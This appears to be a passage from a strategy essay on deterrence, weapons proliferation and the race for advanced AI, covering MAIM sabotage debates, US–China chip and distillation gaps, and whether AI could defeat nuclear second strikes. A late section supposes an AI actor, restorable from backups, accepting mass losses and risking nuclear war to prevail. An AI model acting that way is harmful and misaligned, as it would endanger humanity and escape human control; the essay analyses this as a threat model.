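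A state has little use for an uncontrollable pandemic weapon, since the disease would probably reach its own people. But that risk wouldn't deter someone who wanted to destroy civilisation, so biological weapons could still be very dangerous.

### If every government had had the bomb

A milder thought experiment is to ask how often somebody would have used a nuclear weapon if every government, and nobody else, had possessed at least a few warheads since 1950.

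States would probably have fought fewer wars with each other. Saddam Hussein might not have invaded Iran in 1980 if Iran could have destroyed Baghdad. But some of the remaining wars would probably have turned nuclear. Civil wars might have been nearly as common, and a collapsing government or a rebel army could have got hold of a warhead. Most states would have had no submarines or long-range missiles for decades, so their forces would have been easy to destroy. A state that smuggled a bomb into a port might also have escaped blame.

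Alternatively, the strongest states might have refused to accept such a world. They could have occupied uranium mines, kept missile technology to themselves and held on to their colonies, leaving a few empires to police everyone else. This might have prevented many small nuclear wars, but it would have severely restricted freedom. It would also have required the Soviet Union and China to cooperate instead of arming their allies, and setting up the system might itself have taken a nuclear war.

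A rough calculation shows how restrained governments would have had to be. An average of 150 governments over 76 years gives 11,400 state-years. If each government had a 0.1 per cent chance of using a weapon each year, we would expect about 11 uses by now. At 0.02 per cent, we would expect about two. For no use to be more likely than not, the yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 16,000 for every government, including those losing civil wars. Fear of retaliation might have kept most governments below that rate, but it is hard to believe it would have kept all of them below it.

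### Why numbers defeat deterrence

If 10,000 private groups could carry out a catastrophic attack, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, there would be one attack every ten years on average. If the groups acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent within ten years and over 99 per cent within fifty. Nine states, each with the same yearly chance, would produce one attack every 11,000 years on average.

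Better deterrence might not help much. The average yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 could come from ten groups that each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking and 9,990 that would never do it. If those ten had nothing to lose, a threat that deterred everyone else perfectly would leave the rate of attacks unchanged. Stopping plots or limiting the number of capable groups would do more. If the police caught nine in ten plots, we would expect one attack every hundred years instead of every ten. If there were only 100 capable groups with the original average risk, we would expect one every thousand years.

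Some non-state groups have something to lose. A group that governs territory could lose it, and a group that needs public support may avoid killing on a scale that would disgust its followers. States that shelter terrorists can also be threatened. The United States overthrew the Taliban government in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda, which gives other governments a reason to be careful about whom they shelter. But a group without a sponsor can escape this pressure, and sponsors are less necessary when more people can build a weapon at home.

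### Whether AI will widen access

Fearon expects advanced AI to affect physical security most by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. He doubts that it would let a great power escape nuclear retaliation. But he thinks biological and chemical terrorism was already becoming easier, and that AI would speed this up. He considers it obvious that if AI let people everywhere make and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

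He worries somewhat less about states, because fear of retaliation, arms control and the difficulty of protecting their own populations give them reasons to hold back. Most of these reasons matter little to a small group that wants to cause as much death as possible.

The historical evidence on the forecast is mixed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed about a dozen people, far fewer than it could have hoped. Poor Toulabi stresses that even states have faced huge scientific, financial and organisational barriers to building biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. The Soviet programme had dozens of institutes, which suggests how much work a military arsenal took. But a terrorist group wouldn't need an arsenal if it could release one contagious disease.

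Evidence about AI's contribution is harder to interpret. A February 2025 review of AI and biosecurity, which Fearon cites, found that experts disagreed about whether anyone could effectively design a pandemic pathogen. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so the review is a poor guide to what they can do now. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and that it will make biological weapons much easier to develop. Neither forecast settles how much the practical work in a laboratory would still hold back a small group. AI might also help others design vaccines and treatments, though these would have to reach people before the disease did.

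Fearon's forecast seems more likely to be right about the direction than about any particular date. AI could increase the expected number of attacks even if an attack remained hard for most people. If it raised the number of capable groups from 100 to 1,000 and their motives stayed the same, the expected number of attacks would rise tenfold.

The great powers would have a shared interest in preventing this. Fearon compares it to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to want fewer nuclear states. They could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling scarce materials. But much of the knowledge that could help someone design a disease is also useful for curing one, so governments would find it much harder to restrict, and inspectors would find it harder to tell peaceful work from a weapons programme.

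## How a period of proliferation could favour one developer of advanced AI

The spread of catastrophic weapons could help a single developer of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most strategically important work, in several ways. One is that if AI makes these weapons easier to build, the governments that lead in AI will want to control who else gets AI. With a big enough lead, the developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on everybody else. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would bring a military advantage that perhaps only nuclear weapons could rival.

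Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its steps come from different writers, several of whom think a race for such a lead is a terrible idea. Put together, they suggest four routes:

1. Fear of nuclear retaliation keeps rivals from attacking the leading AI project, so an early lead lasts.
2. Deterrence prevents a great-power war for some years, and only states with chips and an AI industry can use the time to build advanced AI.
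3. Governments agree on rules against AI that can design weapons, and the rules leave only one or two states free to develop the most capable systems.
4. Defence and disasters cost some states much more than others, and the ones that suffer most fall behind.

### Protection from attack

The United States and China have the most advanced AI projects, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI model looks much less threatening than shipping missiles to Cuba. If they are right, the leading developer can keep its lead without much fear of being bombed.

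This assumes that rivals have no good way to stop the project short of war and can't catch up by other means. It also depends on the leading state having its own weapons. The United States and China have had theirs for decades, so it is hard to see how further spread would help either of them. Each new state with such weapons could sabotage an American data centre with less fear of the American response. Spread might help a place like Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and has no nuclear weapons, but trying to build them could provoke the attack they were meant to deter.

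### The case for expecting sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that nuclear weapons won't protect a state's attempt to dominate others through AI. They think rivals would sabotage any such attempt, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that if China were about to build a superintelligence first, Washington would regard this as a threat to the United States' existence, whether or not China could control the system, and might threaten sabotage to stop it from being built.

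Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists what the attacker might do, from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks on data centres, secret sabotage of their cables and power supply, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear attacks. A nuclear attack could be an explosion high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a wide area.

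Fear of retaliation should deter a missile strike much more than a cyberattack. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, as in the earlier examples, and 300 if another state dominated it. If it thinks sabotage would cut its chance of being dominated from 50 to 10 per cent, sabotage reduces its expected loss from domination by 120. A cyberattack with a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war adds an expected loss of 10, so the rival goes ahead. A missile strike with a 20 per cent risk adds 200, so the rival holds back. But if it thinks domination would be as bad as nuclear war, sabotage reduces its expected loss by 400, and it launches the missile strike too. Waltz's argument was weakest for a ruler who expected to lose power unless he attacked, and an approaching superintelligence could put a whole government in that position.

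Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone (70 per cent).
2. China will then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
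3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect. The chances of the other outcomes can be calculated from the same figures.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
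| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Any cases in which nuclear weapons protect an American lead from a China that feels threatened are in the 28 per cent, but so are cases in which China attacks and fails, or holds back because it expects to catch up. In the 30 per cent, China might be right that a lead wouldn't give anyone domination. Or it might be caught by surprise, since Delaney reports that more influential people in China than in America doubt that scaling up today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

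The most alarming figure is the 17 per cent for a scenario in which America keeps racing while China attacks it. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but he admits that hawks might treat any settlement as submission. He also thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

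### RAND's objections and the replies

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates the criticisms that he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation made soon after the MAIM proposal appeared. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. And if one side reached superintelligence before the attack came, it could probably block the attack. They also feared that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

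Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replying that AI projects are easier to disrupt than this suggests. Their data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The RAND critics also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by rivals, and so has little to lose by trying. Suppose a government has a one in ten chance of finishing before sabotage stops it, and values success at 100. Trying is worthwhile unless failure would leave it more than about 11 worse off than giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could be useful without deterring the project completely.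 A state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and rivals could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

The longest argument is about red lines, the actions that would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also treats a clear red line as a condition for deterrence and finds that MAIM doesn't yet meet the conditions. A state could add computing power in small steps, much as Western governments expanded their arms deliveries to Ukraine, and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act.

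Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the red line, meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. They add that vague threats can also work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, though perhaps nobody has wanted to badly enough. In MIRI's analysis, David Abecassis worries that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

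They also say that many objections to MAIM apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence about each other's projects and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals whether or not anybody had adopted MAIM. That seems right, and it counts against any plan for a peaceful race as much as it helps MAIM.

They liken sabotage of AI to the American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but this comparison is less helpful to their case because Iran had no bomb. To stop an American or Chinese AI project by force, a rival would have to attack a nuclear power, and Israel and the United States have made such attacks only on weaker countries.

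Cyberattacks avoid some of this danger, but they may not do enough damage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that few cyberattacks have had much effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. AI might also make the leading project's computers harder to break into. Rivals would then have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing, and missile strikes are the attacks that nuclear weapons deter best. The leading project could therefore become safer from attack as its lead grows, unless its rivals' fear of being dominated grows faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that leaving rivals with only these two options would be dangerously unstable, since a government might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.

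Even successful sabotage would only slow the project, because researchers would keep finding ways to train AI with fewer chips, or with chips spread over many sites. Eventually they would no longer need large data centres to reach the level of capability at which the sabotage began.

### Making AI projects harder to destroy

Two RAND proposals from 2026 would reduce the incentive to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and to develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI-enabled forces. (This is Karl Mueller, not John Mueller, who thinks nuclear weapons are irrelevant.) Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War measures that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable. They aim to keep America's options open however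 the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence about those projects and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Each would hide, disperse and harden its data centres. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because peace then rested on both sides' ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires each side to stay ready to attack first.

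The analogy with protected missiles has a serious flaw, though. A well-protected AI project might eventually let its owner dominate everyone, whereas the better-protected Soviet missiles that Robert McNamara welcomed gave Moscow no way to disarm the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney goes further and suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should favour remote data centres, which an enemy could destroy with little loss of life, and should not seek the highest level of computer security.

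Who is right depends largely on how suddenly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to turn into new products and weapons. No single moment would then justify an attack, and hardening would look like ordinary caution. But the gradual progress that best protects a lead would also make that lead less likely to let one state dominate.

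### Time, chips and the gap between America and China

If deterrence prevents a great-power war for another ten or twenty years, most countries can't use that time to build superintelligence because they don't have the chips, data centres or engineers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accordingly treat chips as a foundation of national power. The extra years of peace would help the leading state in this way only if chips remain scarce and war would otherwise have interrupted its work.

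American chips are still better than Chinese ones. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia on Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China. In November 2026 Washington announced further limits on Chinese access.

Even so, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best publicly available American ones. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters looked for evidence of it in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used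 these to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation lets a developer with few chips buy an expensive answer once and use it many times.

An American official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers gave as much credit to better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, American companies could widen the gap by stopping large-scale copying of their models' answers. But distillation can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the copier still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too much would have to wait for other people's breakthroughs. So distillation better explains how a follower can stay close than how it could take the lead.

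Stealing the model itself would close more of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security. AI companies generally stood at level two or three in 2025, and only level five would stop the most determined operations of a well-equipped state. Delaney notes that a thief with few chips would still be at a disadvantage. With a tenth of the developer's chips, the thief could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model. If those copies were doing AI research, the thief would immediately start falling behind again.

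Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count better algorithms among the drivers of AI progress. Rapid algorithmic progress helps a follower with few chips if it can copy or rediscover the new methods, and hurts it otherwise. Suppose the computation needed to match a given model falls by three quarters each year. A state that can use a tenth as much computation for training as the leading state could then match today's best model in about 20 months, if it learned the same methods. If the requirement only halved each year, it would need more than three years.

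A lead of the same length can also matter more when AI improves faster. If AI's research output doubles every year, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as productive as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as productive. People who expect AI to automate AI research therefore worry about small leads, and are less impressed when a Chinese company matches an American model within half a year. Others expect each further improvement to be harder to find, which would make catching up easier than pushing ahead.

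Comparisons of public models may misstate the gap between developers, because companies hold models back for different lengths of time before announcing them. An essay in Lawfare made this point about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which roughly matched an OpenAI model only a few months after OpenAI announced it. The true gap could be longer or shorter than those few months.

Delay also has dangers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology can do. By her reasoning, slow progress towards advanced AI could give governments more years in which to make a fatal miscalculation. China may not use the time as Americans fear. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

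### Rules that leave one or two developers

The post *AI and Cheap Weapons* warns that the spread of powerful AI would soon let many more people cause mass destruction unless governments act first. It also claims that whoever controlled a superintelligence would dominate everyone without one. A rule meant to stop terrorists could therefore also affect who gains that dominance.

A commenter on *How powerful AIs get cheap* hopes that the United States and China will agree that only they may develop AI capable of producing catastrophic weapons. The commenter thinks this is unlikely for now but possible if the dangers become clear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep advanced chips and the most capable models away from rogue actors, but they want several great powers to balance one another.

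This route depends on governments being able to tell dangerous AI projects from ordinary ones, and algorithmic progress makes that harder every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year, it will be about a thousandth of today's level in five years. Inspectors who began by watching a few giant data centres would then have to watch thousands of smaller ones.

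Other states would also have to accept an agreement that gave two states sole access to superintelligence. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty although it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but those five could not use them to run other countries' affairs. Accepting the superintelligence agreement would require much more trust, and if more countries had catastrophic weapons, more of them could refuse.

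A rule that allows two developers also doesn't determine which one prevails. For only one to remain, somebody would have to force a nuclear-armed state to stop, with the difficulties that critics of MAIM describe. An agreement between the two could favour whichever was ahead when they signed it, so the other would probably demand time to catch up, or inspections that reduced the lead.

### Damage that falls unevenly

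A state can also gain a lead because a catastrophe harms its rivals. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that states that cope well with the disruption AI will cause could overtake states that lead early. The same should be true of disruption from pandemics, cyberattacks and regional nuclear wars. Intriligator and Brito's point that a nuclear war leaves bystanders relatively stronger applies to AI development as well as military power.

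Suppose one state is six months ahead of another in AI development, and a disaster would set back whichever state it hit by two years. If it hit the follower, the gap would grow to two and a half years, and if it hit the leader, the follower would move a year and a half ahead. A dangerous period could thus produce a clear leader even if the contest had been close, though nobody could predict which state it would be.

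The leading state might do better because its AI could help it find flaws in its software or design vaccines sooner. But it also has the most data centres to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that protecting them properly would take a lot of time and effort, and would make a developer less competitive in the meantime. A rival that relies on copying can leave most of that work to the state it copies.

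The leading state may also suffer most if the supply of new chips stops. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. For example, the leading state might have 100 units of computing power and add 60 a year, all from Taiwan, while its rival has 20 and adds 10, and makes 7 of those at home. After two normal years the leading state would have 220 units to its rival's 40, or 5.5 times as many. If a war stopped Taiwanese production for those two years, it would have 100 to 34, less than three times as many. It would still be ahead, because it would keep the chips it already had. But a rival that was losing hope might still see such a war as the easiest way to slow the leader down.

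### A smaller prize

As more states acquire weapons that can survive an attack, each of them has less to fear from a rival's AI, unless the AI can find or disable those weapons. Delaney lists this as the main reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A leading state might still grow very rich, but it couldn't simply give orders to a country that could destroy its cities.

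Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how lower payoffs from racing change the incentive to race. In their example, two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because domination is uncertain, and the payoff to each state if both race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. A state now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. It still does better to race if its rival does, getting 1 point instead of 0, so each would want some assurance that the other will hold back.

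A smaller prize reduces the incentive for sabotage in the same way. If the rival in the earlier example would lose only 20 by falling behind, instead of 300, sabotage would be worth 8 to it, less than it would expect to lose by launching even a cyberattack. The leading project would be safer from attack, but its owner would gain much less by finishing first.

Fear of retaliation could make one state dominant only if it restrained that state's rivals while the state's AI project was still vulnerable, then stopped restraining the state itself once the project had succeeded.

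## Whether other states' weapons would still restrain an AI leader

A state that finished its AI project first would still face countries that could destroy its cities. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, considers three ways the state might overcome their weapons. It could destroy them before anyone fired, build defences good enough to stop any that survived, or weaken a rival so gradually that no single step seemed worth starting a nuclear war over.

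According to the essay, the Cold War was stable partly because military technology advanced slowly. If the United States had possessed modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. In reality, each side had time to adjust to the other's improvements, but rivals might not have time to adjust to advanced AI.

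Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks other states' weapons would not restrain an AI leader. In Situational Awareness he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a state find the quietest submarines, disable missiles with swarms of tiny drones and shoot down any that were launched. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many obstacles might slow progress.

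The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can defeat an army. But even a few surviving nuclear weapons would be too dangerous for an attacker, and the war suggests that destroying them all would be difficult. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks, and American analysts could not confirm afterwards that the aircraft had destroyed any of them.

### Destroying the weapons first

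James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will leave the great powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, which takes thousands of steps that the attacker can never rehearse. A national air traffic system is also very complicated, but engineers can run it every day and fix what goes wrong. An AI could simulate the strike, but it would have to guess at much of what the rival had hidden, and nobody could check whether its estimate of success was reliable.

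Suppose the attack has 1,000 steps that must all work. If each step has a 99.99 per cent chance of working, the whole attack has a 90 per cent chance, but at 99.9 per cent per step that falls to 37 per cent. Backups would improve both figures, but planners would still find it hard to tell from a simulation which was closer to the truth.

The defender can make a disarming attack harder without advanced AI of its own. Fearon suggests building decoys and cutting command systems off more thoroughly from outside networks (air-gapping). Commanders can choose routes by tossing a coin in private, since no AI can predict a toss it has no information about. They can also send orders in codes that both ends keep on paper. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control commanders' minds would defeat these measures, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the main worry. Delaney, who takes superintelligence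 very seriously, also expects a disarming attack to fall short, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who asks in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) whether better computers could ever give a commander a complete picture of the enemy's forces. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two reasons for doubt in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. One is that faulty sensors or enemy tricks may produce false reports. Collecting more reports doesn't help an analyst decide which to disbelieve, because that requires a theory from outside the data, and the theory may be wrong.

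Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much more work a problem takes as it gets bigger. If each of 20 sightings could be either a missile truck or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 sightings, there are about a trillion. More data rules out some combinations, but the work of fitting everything together can grow too fast for any computer to finish before the trucks move and the answer becomes useless.

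Lin admires the argument but points out that it holds only for the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly. This only partly weakens Geist's claim, because a nearly correct list of submarines is little use to an attacker who has to sink all of them, and a defender with decoys will try to create the worst case. The defender can also test its tricks against its own forces, which it knows far better than the attacker does.

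AI would also help states hide their weapons. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine and AI that feeds false images into satellite data. It expects any lead in the contest between hiding and finding weapons to be short-lived and hard to measure.

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might help an attacker find and destroy different types of nuclear weapons. They think submarines would be the hardest target. Sea water blocks radar and distorts sound, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes run into each other. One boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could ruin the attacker. They think AI would be more useful against missile trucks, because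 it could sort through pictures that governments already have but lack the staff to study. But a defender could respond by stringing netting over roads or making the trucks drive faster.

An attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if its leaders were dead.

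Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less certain about what would happen if AI improved very fast. The danger would then depend on whether rivals could adapt quickly enough. Rivals would notice a state filling the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice that it had found a much better way to analyse data it was already collecting. This is probably the best reason to doubt Fearon, whose countermeasures are cheap and plausible but require rivals to realise they need them.

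*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how quickly plans could go out of date. In the example, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve new missile submarines. Before the last one made its first patrol, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level expected by the time that submarine retired. The example is not a forecast, and research on making submarines quieter might also speed up, but a state without strong AI would benefit less from that.

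### Stopping the retaliation

A leader that couldn't destroy every weapon might hope to shoot down the rest, but at present this costs far too much. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to be reasonably sure of destroying one North Korean missile soon after launch, because the interceptors would have to be spread around the planet. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate that a system that might block North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

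Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the main obstacle to missile defence is its cost, which AI could reduce. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter a weapon relative to what the other side spent on it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork and the interceptor cost only $100,000, while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the rival would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

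That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys would still be much cheaper than either. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve. At two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, making and launching the products takes between 31 and 51 per cent of spending, so if AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he does expect. Still, a leader with an economy many times larger than its rival's might not need interceptors to be cheaper than missiles.

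Defences also take years to build, and a rival could spend that time adding warheads or finding other ways to deliver them. Fearon points out that a bomb can arrive by sea or in a smuggler's cargo. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

The essay considers a first strike combined with missile defence more plausible than either alone. If a strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each enemy warhead, and defences stop 95 per cent of those that survive, each warhead has a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing, assuming that every warhead's fate is independent. The table applies this to four of today's stockpiles.

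| Rival | Warheads in stockpile | Average number that land | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0.09 | 8% |
| China | 620 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Russia | 4,400 | 2.2 | 89% |

Both rates are invented and strongly favour the attacker, though some of these warheads could not reach a distant enemy anyway. The leader in the earlier examples, who stood to win 10 and lose 1,000, would not attack even North Korea. But one bomb would do less harm than a loss of 1,000 implies. If each warhead that landed did the attacker 200 units of harm, the expected loss would be 6 against North Korea and 17 against Pakistan. The leader would then attack North Korea but not the other three.

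Strategists disagree about whether a leader would think this way. Winter-Levy says that most academics consider it pointless to destroy 90 per cent of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. American governments have long planned to limit the damage anyway, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. In peacetime the academics are probably right, since no likely gain would justify losing two cities. But a leader convinced that war was coming regardless might well agree with the governments.

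### Pressure without a war

The slow route avoids attacking the weapons themselves. In *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the leading state builds overwhelming conventional forces and asks for one concession at a time. Meanwhile, it damages its rival's industry and research with deniable attacks and uses propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. The precedent is the arms race through which the United States helped to exhaust the Soviet Union without defeating it in battle.

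Nobody can know in advance which demand a leader will not tolerate, because that depends on his pride, his position at home and what he thinks threatens his survival. The essay tentatively predicts that AI will be very effective at manipulating leaders who have no AI to advise them, and much less effective against those who do.

Fearon expects such pressure to turn into the contests in risk-taking that Schelling described, in which caring more about the outcome can make up for being weaker. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons programme.

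North Korea is useful evidence because the wealth gap between it and its adversaries is already as wide as anything AI is likely to produce soon. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. But North Korea gets food and coal from China, so its survival doesn't show that a state could hold out if every large economy turned against it. Its conventional threat to Seoul also protects it.

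Nuclear weapons also protect only what a state would plausibly risk destruction to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that an AI leader could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions. If China were that leader, America's arsenal would still protect American soil, but few people would believe an American threat of nuclear war over the South China Sea.

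### China, Russia and the small nuclear powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions about different countries, and argues that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, even with a lead in AI. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry and could use AI to protect its leaders from manipulation, automate its factories and design new weapons. Each improvement would make a first strike less certain to succeed, which would give China time to make the next one.

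Russia has seven times as many warheads as China but almost no AI industry. According to the essay, Russia's trade and conventional forces are likely to matter less as other economies grow. Eventually it would have only the threat of nuclear war to bargain with, and would be vulnerable to political collapse. China could prevent this by supplying Russia with chips and AI models. The smaller nuclear powers are in the weakest position. They have few warheads, and most depend heavily on trade with stronger states, so they might become vassals even if nobody attacked them.

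Going by the table, Russia should be the safest of these countries. The essay ranks China higher, arguing that a deterrent only protects a state temporarily, which is no help to a state that can't use the time to improve its weapons. Fearon would reply that the protection may not be temporary. North Korea has been poor and isolated for decades, and its ruling family is still in power.

The Soviet collapse supports each side in part. Thousands of warheads did not save the Soviet state, but nobody invaded it, and Russia kept the arsenal and continued to defy the United States. The essay therefore makes a good case that states without AI would lose influence, but its further claim that they will eventually be destroyed is much harder to support. A government facing collapse may also be the most dangerous kind to pressure, since Waltz's argument was weakest for rulers who expected to lose everything.

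### An actor that can be restored from copies

Retaliation deters people because they can't replace what they would lose. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI's position could be different. Its hardware could be spread over many places, and backups could replace any copies that a nuclear attack destroyed. It might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything.

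The essay's author agreed and concluded more broadly that the size of the lead an actor needs depends on what it values. A government that cares about its citizens would want to be almost certain of escaping retaliation before it attacked. Suppose such a government would count the loss from a nuclear attack as 1,000, while an actor that could rebuild afterwards would count it as 50. For a prize worth 10, the government would attack only if the chance of retaliation were below 1 per cent, but the other actor would attack at any chance below 20 per cent.

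But besides copies of its software, the AI would need working chips, electricity and factories. As long as those depend on people, it would lose a great deal if the people died. The essay warns that leaders whose factories and armies ran without workers or soldiers would have one less practical reason to protect their citizens. It suggests that they would be more likely to take risks in disputes over resources than to start a nuclear war on purpose.

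### Many small deterrents

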